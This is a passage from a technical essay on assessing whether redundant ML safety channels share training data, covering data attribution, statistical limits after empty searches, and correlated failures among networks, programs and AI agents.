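Part of the gap comes from what the test measures. MAGIC predicts how one particular run would have changed, with the starting weights and data order held fixed. Other tests ask what would happen on average over new runs, and there the noise lowers every method's score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, estimated that on CIFAR-10 the variance from retraining noise was typically 3.43 times the variance from changing the data. By their formula, even a perfect prediction of average behaviour would have a correlation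 of only

1 / √(1 + 3.43/R)

with results averaged over R retrainings per group. That is 0.48 for one retraining, 0.77 for five and 0.92 for 20. On a GPT-2 task similar to the one in the table, they obtained 0.46 for EK-FAC by combining ten models and averaging five retrainings. An assessor shouldn't compare scores from different papers without checking how each paper dealt with noise.

MAGIC needs more computation when there are more errors to explain. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by tracing weighted combinations of test images. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, 500 separate traces scored 0.91, while 100 traces of combinations scored 0.45. An assessor could also use a single trace to find each training example's total effect on the coincident failures, but that total could hide an example that caused some failures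 and prevented others.

Long training runs are a more serious obstacle. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to the full training of a language model with 86 million weights. After 30,518 steps, 45% of the scores had become too large for the computer to represent. Limiting their growth fixed the overflow, but their agreement with retraining was still poor, at 0.17 to 0.22. On a model with 152 million weights, agreement was 0.86 to 0.99 over four stretches of 100 steps each.

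These methods also depend on details of training that an outsider may not know. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a method that assumes plain gradient descent, although developers now mostly use AdamW. Accounting for AdamW raised the method's correlation with retraining results from 0.12 to 0.51 in one test on a small image network, and from 0.48 to 0.84 in one on GPT-2. The carmaker can retrain A and record every step, but B has no training log, so the assessor can use only methods that work from its final weights.

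### A procedure for two channels

No published study appears to apply attribution to redundant safety channels. The nearest precedent is *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022), which compares two ways of training a model by the training examples that the resulting models rely on. One comparison led the researchers to test whether image classifiers were using webs to recognise spiders. Adding a web to random pictures raised "spider" confidence by 15% in models trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, and by 1% in models trained without those changes. But ModelDiff directly compares how much the models rely on each example, so both must have the same training set. Redundant channels usually have different training sets, so the assessor has to match examples by content.

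The assessor first runs both channels on the same labelled inputs and collects those that both get wrong, along with similar inputs that both get right for comparison. For each input, an attribution method then ranks each channel's own training examples by how strongly they pushed that channel towards the wrong answer. For a detector, the calculation should use the loss for the missed pedestrian, not for the whole image.

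The assessor keeps the most influential examples from each channel (for example, the top 20) and uses near-duplicate and embedding searches to find matches between the two lists. Some lists will match even when shared data did not cause the failure, because the most influential examples for a foggy street are likely to be other foggy streets. The assessor should therefore check whether the match rate is higher among the failures than among the comparison inputs. The assessor can then remove the matched examples and retrain to test whether they contributed to the errors.

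This example uses the two language models that screen maintenance reports, again with invented numbers. Both training sets survive, and based on the earlier search, an estimated 3,460 of the first model's 100,000 reports have a duplicate in the second model's data. On a test set, both models miss the same 80 dangerous reports. The assessor picks 80 similar dangerous reports that both models flag correctly, then lists 20 training reports for each model and each test report.

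The two lists share at least one duplicate for 28 of the 80 failures (35%) and for 8 of the 80 comparison reports (10%). The difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 37. The true uncertainty is larger, because several failures trace back to the same training reports.

The matches for the 28 failures involve only 40 of the first model's reports, mostly about slow hydraulic leaks that someone had marked as harmless. The assessor removes all 40, along with any paraphrases, and retrains the first model five times. On average, the retrained model flags 19 of the 28 dangerous reports. When the assessor instead removes 40 other reports about hydraulic leaks, the model flags only 3. The same test on the second model gives similar results. A small fraction of the overlap therefore caused many of the shared errors, and correcting the labels on those 40 reports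 would be more useful than removing all 3,460 duplicates.

### How attribution goes wrong

Methods that remove one training example at a time can miss the influence of repeated examples, a criticism made in *Integrated Influence* (2025). If a training set contains 20 copies of a mislabelled photograph, removing one hardly changes the model, because it still learns the same mistake from the other 19.

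In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on invented facts and measured what share of the documents stating a fact each attribution method ranked at the top. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45, partly because the methods averaged over every word when only a few words stated the fact. Using a different loss and counting only the highest-scoring words raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points in six methods.

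The assessor can reduce the problem by grouping near-duplicates before ranking, but adding up scores within a group can also mislead. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes two pairs of example groups, where a model succeeds only if it trains on at least one group from each pair. All four groups get the same score, so any two have the same total, but the model succeeds with two groups from different pairs and fails with two from the same pair. Retraining the model without the whole group is a better test.

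Rankings can also change from one training run to the next. Lee and colleagues trained models on the same blocks of text but varied the random seed, batch size or training algorithm. Correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, and the top 5% overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Two channels trained on identical data might therefore produce lists that hardly match. Before relying on a low match rate, the assessor should train two copies of one channel from different seeds and check whether the procedure detects that they share all their data.

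Results for broad types of data were more stable. In the same study, worked arithmetic examples were consistently over-represented among the most influential blocks, both the most harmful and the most helpful. An assessor could similarly check whether images from one labelling vendor are over-represented among the most harmful examples for both channels. However, removing all the worked examples reduced the number of test problems solved from 148 out of 200 to zero, so a group with many harmful examples may still be essential.

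Attribution ranks only examples that are in the training data, so it cannot identify what is missing. If neither A nor B trained on images of wheelchair users, both may fail to detect wheelchair users for that reason. Attribution would still list training examples for each miss, perhaps images of people sitting on benches, and the two detectors' lists might not overlap. The assessor could then wrongly conclude that the failures had separate causes.

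Counting how often something appears in the training data can suggest a gap. *FailureAtlas* (2025) found that the things an image generator drew badly tended to be rare in its training data. But the generator also failed on some fairly common subjects, such as badminton, so rarity doesn't explain every error. A stronger test is to add pictures of wheelchair users to A's training set, retrain A, and see whether it stops missing them.

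Losing part of a dataset similarly leaves training images that the assessor can't check. The assessor finds 60 test images in which A and B miss the same pedestrian, and 60 similar ones in which both detect the pedestrian. EK-FAC can rank only the 250,000 surviving images for B, and it can't rank any images from either detector's pretraining. Reviewers find no scene that appears in both detectors' lists for either set of test images.

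To judge how informative that result is, the assessor trains a copy of A with some deliberately mislabelled images. The method lists at least one of the images responsible for 40% of the errors they cause. Suppose 12 of the 60 real failures each came from one scene present in both training sets. The assessor finds a given scene only if the method lists it for both detectors (0.4 × 0.4), B's image of it has survived (0.25), and the reviewers recognise the match (0.7, as in the earlier scene search). The chance is about 2.8% for each failure, so the assessor would miss all 12 about 71% of the time.

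## What an empty search result can show

The assessor has found no sign that A and B share training data. Searches found no copies of A's images among B's 250,000 surviving images and no shared scenes in a sample of 3,000, and B did no better on A's images than chance would explain. Results like these are evidence against sharing only to the extent that the search would probably have found shared material if it existed, because a search that can't detect shared material finds nothing whether or not the datasets overlap.

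### The upper limit after a random sample

Suppose a share p of B's surviving images show a scene that is also in A's training images, and the search recognises such an image with probability r, its recall. An image drawn at random then produces a hit with probability pr, so the probability of no hits among n images is

(1 − pr)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. A larger share would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time. With perfect recall the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule of three to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 operations without a complication. With imperfect recall the limit becomes

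p ≈ 3 / (n × r)

Vets face the same problem when they try to show that an animal population is free of a disease. Cameron and Baldock objected in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* (1998) that most such surveys assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. Ausvet's *Important formulae for surveillance* includes the correction for an imperfect test, with the test's sensitivity in place of recall.

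With a sample of 3,000 images and the 70% recall that the assessor measured on planted pairs, the limit is 3/2,100, or 0.14%. That is about 360 of the 250,000 surviving images. If recall was 65%, the bottom of its confidence interval, the limit rises only to about 385 images.

Differences in recall between scenes matter more. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 images show pedestrians at night, and recall for those is 40%. The limit for this group is about 12%, or 600 of the roughly 5,000 such images among the survivors. This is higher than the limit of 360 for all the images together, which was calculated by assuming shared scenes were as easy to recognise as the average planted pair.

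The limit is also a poor estimate of the actual overlap. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that using 95% limits to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. For example, if a sample of 300 images from another supplier also produced no hits, with the same recall, that supplier's limit would be 1.4%, ten times B's, only because the sample was smaller. A carmaker that treated the limits as estimates would choose B without good reason. Winkler and colleagues recommend putting all the available information into a prior probability instead.

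### What the lost images could contain

The limit of 360 applies only to the surviving images. All 750,000 lost images could show scenes that A also learned from, so the worst case for B's whole dataset is about 75%. Even a perfect search of all 250,000 surviving images would leave it at 75%. The worst case for copies of A's images is 40% of B's dataset, because A has only 400,000 images to copy. B's dataset would then include every image the carmaker used to train A.

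If the surviving images were a random quarter of the original dataset, the 3,000 images would be a random sample of all 1,000,000, and the 0.14% limit would apply to the whole dataset. The worst case would then fall from about 750,000 images to about 1,430. Because this assumption changes the result so much, it needs strong support, which it seldom has.

Data often goes missing because of what it contains. When Kocur cleaned scans of old Polish texts, one filter removed 9.9% of the lines, but those lines contained 52% of the digits, so the remaining text has too few tables and price lists. The collection also has nothing from the Polish National Library's online archive, which holds the best newspapers of the period, because the server required a login at the time. Similarly, B's supplier might have deleted licensed footage when the licence expired. The deleted images would then be the most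 likely to have come from a source that others also used.

When whole disks are lost, an empty search result can be weak evidence, even if chance decided which disk survived. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the supplier bought a batch of the carmaker's footage, and that any such batch would have been on one of four disks. The assessor searches the one surviving disk, with a 90% chance of recognising the batch if it is there, and finds nothing. The probability that the supplier bought the batch falls only from 50% to 44%, because the batch would most likely have been on one of the three lost disks.

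The assessor can check whether the surviving images are a random quarter of the dataset by comparing them with any record that describes the whole. If the labelling invoices list footage from twelve cities and the surviving images come from three, they are not a random sample. A good match is weaker evidence that they are, since the supplier could have lost the images from one source in every city.

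### A negative test on the model

B trained on the lost images too, so a test on B can provide evidence about them. How much we can conclude from the result depends on the test's power to detect sharing, its false positive rate and the prior probability of sharing. Bayes' rule combines these as it did for single records, but tests on whole datasets can have far more power, so a negative result can be stronger evidence against sharing. The table assumes a false positive rate of 5%.

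| Power of the test | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% | 46% | 77% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 17% | 46% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | 17% |

If an assessor starts at even odds that the two models shared training data, a negative result from a test with 80% power lowers the probability of sharing to 17%, while a negative result from a test with 20% power lowers it only to 46%. The starting probability matters as much as the test's power. An assessor who was already 80% sure of sharing, perhaps because both companies had licensed footage from the same broker, would still be at 46% after a negative result from the test with 80% power.

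A test's power also depends on how much the models share. The dataset test on B had an 80% chance of detecting the use of 11% of A's images, but only about a 16% chance of detecting the use of 3%, or 12,000 images. If B was equally likely beforehand to have trained on those 12,000 images or on none of A's images, the negative result leaves a 47% probability that it trained on them. The test had a 46% chance of detecting the use of half of A's images of pedestrians at night, which leaves a 36% probability under the same assumption. These figures don't apply to different photographs of the same scenes, so the worst case for scenes is still 75%.

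Power calculated from a formula can be too optimistic, so simulating the test is a safer way to judge how much a negative result shows. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) derived a formula for the smallest share an audit can detect, of the same kind as the one used for B, and checked it on language models with known training texts. In nine cases they used the formula to choose a sample size that should have given 80% power, but the actual power was between 1% and 74%. The formula gave very small sample sizes, for which its approximations are probably least accurate. When they chose the sample size by simulating the actual test, power was between 78% and 92% in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, the simulations showed that no sample size they tried could be relied on to reach 80%.

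### Searching for the wrong thing or in the wrong place

Recall measured on one kind of copy doesn't carry over to another. Shihab and colleagues continued training a small language model on text that included up to 200 quiz questions, each appearing four times in one of several forms. They then measured how many standard deviations the model's scores on those questions differed from those of a model trained without them.

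| Form in the training data | Average shift in score |
|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 |
| Words in shuffled order | 0.44 |
| Answer only | −0.01 |

The sample a test needs grows with the inverse square of the shift, so detecting paraphrases would take about twice as large a sample as detecting exact copies, and detecting shuffled text about five times as large. These ratios are rough because the amount of training text differed between the forms. Training on the answers alone left no measurable trace. Because detection depends on the form of the shared material, the copy search's 92% recall can't be applied to shared scenes.

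Later training can hide earlier exposure. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, studied a test that gives a model the first part of a published maths problem and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word from the first 60% of the text. A model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from it completed only 2.6%. Anand can't prove that the newer model still benefits from the original model's exposure, but advises treating a negative result as weak evidence that a model wasn't exposed. Similarly, if B's supplier had pretrained B on the carmaker's footage and then fine-tuned it heavily on other images, a test on the final model might miss the footage.

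A search also misses any source the assessor didn't think to include. Anand looked for 15-word passages from 346 of the same maths problems in the full training data of OLMo 2, and found matches for 183. Only 28 of those had a match in the general web text. Searching only the web text would have missed 85% of the matches, most of which were in specialised maths collections.

The assessor can allow for this by multiplying the test's power by the probability that the shared source is on the list of candidate datasets. If there is a 50% chance that the list includes it, a test with 80% power has an overall power of 40%. A negative result would then lower the probability that the models share a source from 50% to 39%.

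### Several methods with one blind spot

Several empty searches count as separate confirmations only if they tend to miss different things. If two searches have recalls r₁ and r₂ and their misses are independent, the probability that at least one finds a shared item is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

Two searches with 70% recall each would together find 91% of the overlap if their misses are independent, but only 70% if they always miss the same items.

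Published filters for removing test questions from training data can miss many of the same duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tried five filters on the semantic duplicates they had confirmed for the programming benchmark CodeForces. The best filter caught 6.5%, and all five together caught 10.9%, compared with the roughly 18% expected if their misses had been independent. For the MBPP benchmark, seven filters together caught 0.57%. Most of the filters look for shared wording, so five empty results from them would be little better evidence of absence than one.

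Repeating one test on several models can mislead in a similar way. Zarzecki and colleagues tested seven medical language models for training on MedQA-USMLE, a set of exam questions, and the 2024 dataset inference test missed this training in all seven.

A well-documented example from outside machine learning is the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009. Ships listened for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) estimated that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving a crash and that the ships had a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within range. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 92%. If they always survived or failed together, it was 72%. The researchers settled on 77%, giving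 more weight to the second case.

The wreck was in an area the ships had covered thoroughly, but both beacons had apparently failed. Searchers found it in 2011, after a week-long sonar search of the area that Stone and colleagues had identified. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that they would not have found it if they had ruled out the area the ships had covered.

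The assessor of A and B can measure how dependent two searches are. Suppose the assessor runs a second encoder on the same 300 planted pairs of photographs. The first encoder led reviewers to 210 of them, and the second leads them to 200. If the misses were independent, the two encoders together should find about 270 pairs. They find only 225, a combined recall of 75%, because both often fail to match a daytime photograph with one taken at night. The second encoder therefore lowers the limit for the 3,000 sampled images only from 0.14% to 0.13%.

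### Testing the claim that overlap is small

An ordinary significance test assumes no overlap and rejects that assumption only if the data contradict it, so a weak test favours anyone hoping to find no overlap. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) describe a medical trial that enrolled 100 patients but needed 1,800. It had a 5% chance of detecting the difference its researchers considered worthwhile. The researchers still concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points.

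Equivalence testing, as in Liu and Gandy's test for whole datasets, reverses the usual starting assumption. The assessor chooses a margin in advance, assumes the overlap is at least that large, and concludes that it is smaller only if the 95% upper limit on the overlap is below the margin. A weak search produces a high upper limit, so it doesn't support that conclusion.

Shihab and colleagues changed one of their checks in this way. They needed pairs of text collections that a classifier couldn't tell apart, and at first accepted any pair in which they detected no difference. Later they required the upper confidence limit of the classifier's AUC to be no more than 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. One pair they had accepted earlier failed this check because its upper limit was 0.579.

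For A and B, suppose the assessor had set a margin of 0.5% for shared scenes among the surviving images. The limit of 0.14% is below that margin, so the search supports the claim for those images as a whole, but not for pedestrians at night, where the limit is 12%.

The dataset test on B found no significant overlap with A's images, but it doesn't rule out overlap above the 5% margin. The average difference in scores was 0.01 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.014, which gives a p-value of about 0.24. The upper limit on the difference is 0.01 + 1.645 × 0.014, or about 0.033. Full use of A's images would have produced a difference of 0.31, so B could have trained on nearly 11% of them, or about 43,000 images. That exceeds the margin, so the test doesn't support the claim. Even if B had trained on none of A's images, the assessor would need about 26,000 matched pairs for an 80%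 chance of meeting the margin, and the carmaker's held-out drives contain only about 21,000 images.

The margin should depend on the harm that overlap could do, and it can't be derived from statistics. A's 2,000 images of pedestrians at night are 0.5% of its training set, so B could have trained on all of them and still be within a 5% margin for the whole set. The assessor should set separate margins for the scenes that matter most. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) recommends publishing the data and procedure behind a check of this kind, so that sceptics can try to overturn the result with a stronger check.

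### When an empty search is strong evidence

If both datasets survive in full, an empty search can be very strong evidence that they have no overlap at the level searched. According to the manual for epiR, a software package for disease surveys, only a perfect test on every member of a population can truly demonstrate freedom from disease. Comparing the SHA-256 hashes of every file in two complete datasets comes very close to that standard for identical files. The comparison would not show whether the models fail together, since models can share errors without sharing data.

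Banaei and colleagues came close to the same standard for long passages of text. To check that their test documents were new to OLMo 2, they searched all 13 parts of its published training data, 8.3 tebibytes in total, and removed 156 test documents as a result. They claim only that the remaining documents share no passage of 40 words or more with that data, and note that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

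The copy search between A and B's surviving images was also exhaustive, so it had no sampling error. Its recall was 92%, so it had an 8% chance of missing a single shared copy and a 0.6% chance of missing both of two copies, if misses are independent. The assessor can therefore rule out two or more shared copies with more than 95% confidence. For pedestrians at night, where recall was 70%, the assessor can rule out three or more.

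These limits fail if the supplier put every image through an edit that the assessor never tried. Stone and colleagues had a similar doubt about the first six days of the Air France search, when aircraft and ships found no debris. They assigned a 70% probability that this search was ineffective for unknown reasons. If the assessor starts from even odds of sharing and assigns even a 5% probability to an unforeseen edit that hides every copy, an empty search can't lower the probability of sharing below about 5%, however many images it covers. To reduce that doubt, the assessor could ask the supplier for a few images in both original and processed form, and check whether the search matches them.

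## Why models trained on separate data still fail together

Even if B's supplier found its missing records and they showed that A and B shared no training data, both models could still miss a person in a dark coat at the edge of the headlights. Engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the output that most versions agree on.

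### The variance of difficulty

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) treats program versions as random draws from all those that programmers might write for one specification. Let θ(x) be the share of these possible versions that fail on input x, so a high θ(x) means that x is a difficult input. A randomly drawn version fails with probability p, the average of θ over the inputs met in use.

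Now draw two versions separately. On one particular input, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty from one input to another. A variance can't be negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two figures are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

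Suppose two developers who share nothing each build a pedestrian detector. Neither detector misses a pedestrian in 99% of scenes, but in the other 1%, which are at night, each has an independent 10% chance of a miss. Each detector then fails in one of every 1,000 scenes. Both fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of scenes, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the product of their failure rates.

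The effect can occur even if no input makes every version fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no input causes more than a tenth of the possible versions to fail, and the average version fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. By their formula, two such versions would fail together about 145 times as often as independence predicts. Majority voting would need 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, whereas independence predicts that it would need five.

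The formula describes the average over many pairs. A particular pair may do better, and Eckhardt and Lee note that two versions could fail on entirely different inputs. The theory is a reason not to assume that A and B are independent, but we can't calculate their joint failure rate from it.

Shared training data adds another term. On a given input, some training sets would lead more models to fail than others would. Let V(x) be the variance of that share across the possible training sets, and let θ(x) now be its average. By the same algebra, two models trained on one set fail together with probability

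P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ) + E[V]

Proof that two models share no data removes only the last term.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. For example, a camera might work poorly in the dark and a radar beside metal barriers. As Ghanem explains, Littlewood and Miller showed that such a pair can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. But if the same underlying difficulty drives both functions, the covariance can't be negative. That is the more likely case for A and B, which both detect pedestrians in camera images.

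### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections justified launching an interceptor missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

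The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, we would expect about 127 such tests if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed at once in two tests.

About half the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis rather than to the specification.

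The result was controversial because engineers were already using duplicate programs in aircraft and railway signalling. Knight and Leveson expected critics to object that the programmers were students, and pointed out that the student with the most experience of this kind of programming had made several of the common mistakes. They also expected the objection that the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and answered that engineers would probably duplicate only small, critical parts of a large system. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so shared teaching doesn't fully explain them. The argument continued for years, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some proponents of N-version programming of making inaccurate statements about their work.

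Their conclusion was narrower than the dispute suggests. They had tested one problem, and they accepted that several versions might still be more reliable than one, but they objected to calculating the whole system's reliability as if the versions failed independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and 121 of the 210 possible pairs among them failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required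 the smallest circle that contains them.

Taking the majority answer of three programs still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program had 10,469 failures, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Most of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that program. The experiment also can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of shared data, because the models probably learned from much of the same public code.

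### Image networks with nothing in common

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, could separate the two because they controlled the training. They trained pairs of small image networks on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, and on CIFAR-10. The networks in each pair shared either all or none of their training images, and had the same or different designs and the same or different methods for setting their random starting weights. Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation between the networks' errors, which is 0 if the networks fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

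| What the two networks shared | EMNIST: correlation | EMNIST: accuracy | CIFAR-10: correlation | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, design and starting method | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Data only | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Design and starting method only | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| None of these | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Changing the networks' design or starting method made almost no difference to the correlation. Training them on separate data reduced it, but even networks with nothing in common had a correlation of about 0.6. The EMNIST figures suggest that networks trained on the same data would have kept roughly four-fifths of their correlation if they had been trained on separate data.

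The networks with separate data were also less accurate, which cancelled the benefit. If two networks each fail with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ (rho), then

P(both fail) = ρp(1 − p) + p²

By this formula, the two EMNIST networks failed together on about 6.5% of images whether or not they had trained on the same data. On CIFAR-10, training on separate data raised the joint failure rate from about 22% to 26%. An assessor who looked only at the correlation would have thought the separated pairs were safer.

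The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. The correlation was about 1 in the most certain group and around 0.25 in the least certain. Some of the confident errors may have come from mislabeled images, which both networks would appear to get wrong. But if the errors were real, a system that sent images for review only when its networks were uncertain would miss these shared failures.

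They also tried training the networks to make different errors, by penalizing them when both made the same one. A mild penalty reduced the correlation on EMNIST to about 0.5 and made the pair's combined answer almost one percentage point more accurate. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but lowered average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

Networks given different views of the same objects made less correlated errors. In another experiment, five networks each learned to recognise three-dimensional handwritten digits from 3D-MNIST from a different angle. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.25, compared with about 0.7 for five networks that were all given the same EMNIST images. At least one of the five 3D-MNIST networks was right 97% of the time, but the figure would have been almost 100% if their errors were independent. The comparison with EMNIST is rough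 because the 3D-MNIST networks were individually much less accurate, at 70% to 82%. Five angles on a digit are also a poor substitute for different sensors, such as a camera and a radar. All five 3D-MNIST networks learned from the same digits, so the view each was given seems to have mattered more than whether their training examples came from the same objects.

A correlation of 0.6 would be very damaging to a safety system. If two detectors each fail once in 1,000 demands, then

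P(both fail) = 0.6 × 0.001 × 0.999 + 0.001² ≈ 0.0006

or about 6 in 10,000. That is 600 times the one in a million that independence predicts, and the second detector would catch only about four in ten of the first one's failures. The correlation has much the same effect here as β does in the beta-factor model.

The correlation of 0.6 may not apply to real detectors, because it was measured on tiny networks that failed on a tenth to a third of their images. It could be quite different for detectors that fail once in 1,000. In the night-scene example above, it is only about 0.1. If every detector failed on the same one scene in 1,000 and on no others, it would be 1.

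### Language models from different makers

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. But accurate models also tended to agree more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for both factors.

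The measure shows whether two models give the same wrong answer, not how often both are wrong. Identical wrong answers matter in a system that raises an alarm when its channels disagree, because they trigger no alarm. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the agreement, since two models that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong. This would affect accurate models most, because they have fewer real errors.

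Studies of generated programs measure joint failure more directly. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs written by twelve models in five languages. According to Ghanem, programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than independence predicts. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given.

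*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, August 2026) reports an experiment that varied how much two AI agents had in common. For each combination, the agents worked in sequence on 6,000 tasks, and fixed rules determined whether each agent had failed.

| Models used by the two agents | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed |
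|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Different models, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Different models, different companies | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

Two agents running copies of the same model both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Using models from different companies reduced this overlap only slightly.

The second agent received the first one's work, so some failures may have passed from one to the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested agents that worked side by side without seeing each other's output, and their failures were still strongly associated. In the weakest case, with models from different companies, the odds that one agent failed were about 18 times higher if the other had failed. Using a different model reduced the association in every arrangement, but choosing it from a different company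 made no consistent further difference. These agents failed on more than a third of their tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence about a pair of channels that seldom fail.

Models can also acquire traits from generated data that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a language model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on the numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too. The effect generally did not appear when the two models came from different pretrained models. Searching the numbers for shared content would not have revealed the connection. If B's supplier used generated data, the assessor should ask which model produced it and whether that model and B came from the same pretrained model.

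### Measuring coincident failures

Running A and B on the same labelled images measures the effect of every cause at once, including difficulty, a shared sensor and shared data. Ghanem proposes a coincident-failure ratio, which compares how often two components fail together with how often they would if they were independent. He defines it for a program's author and its tester, and the version for two channels is

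R = n × n_AB / (n_A × n_B)

Here n is the number of test inputs, n_A and n_B are the numbers of inputs on which channels A and B fail, and n_AB is the number on which both fail. A ratio of 1 indicates independence.

The 60 images in which A and B missed the same pedestrian came from a test set of 100,000. A missed 150 pedestrians in total and B missed 200. Independence predicts 150 × 200 / 100,000, or 0.3 coincident failures, so the ratio is 60/0.3, or 200. To calculate a confidence interval, the assessor works with the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of about

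√(1/n_AB − 1/n_A − 1/n_B + (2R − 1)/n)

That is about 0.095 here, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 166 to 241. The true interval is wider if several failures came from the same drive. The assessor can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole drives and recalculating the ratio.

None of the earlier searches found shared data, but B still misses 40% of the pedestrians that A misses. This overlap matters more for the pair's safety than the failure to find shared data, no matter how many searches were run.

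The assessor should report the joint failure rate as well as the ratio. Here it is 6 in 10,000, with an interval of about 4.6 to 7.7. The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the higher of the two failure rates, so it is always low for channels that fail often. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, two copies of one model nearly always failed together, but their ratio was only about 2.5. Other measures have similar problems. By one common measure, agents from the same company overlapped less than agents from different companies, but only because one of the same-company agents failed much more often than the other.

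Errors in the test labels can also make two detectors appear to fail together. If an annotator had marked a signpost as a pedestrian, both detectors would correctly ignore it and both would be counted as wrong. When detectors fail on about one image in 1,000, one such label per 1,000 images could produce most of the apparent coincident failures. Reviewers should therefore check every image on which both detectors appear to fail. In this case, they confirm that all 60 images show a visible pedestrian.

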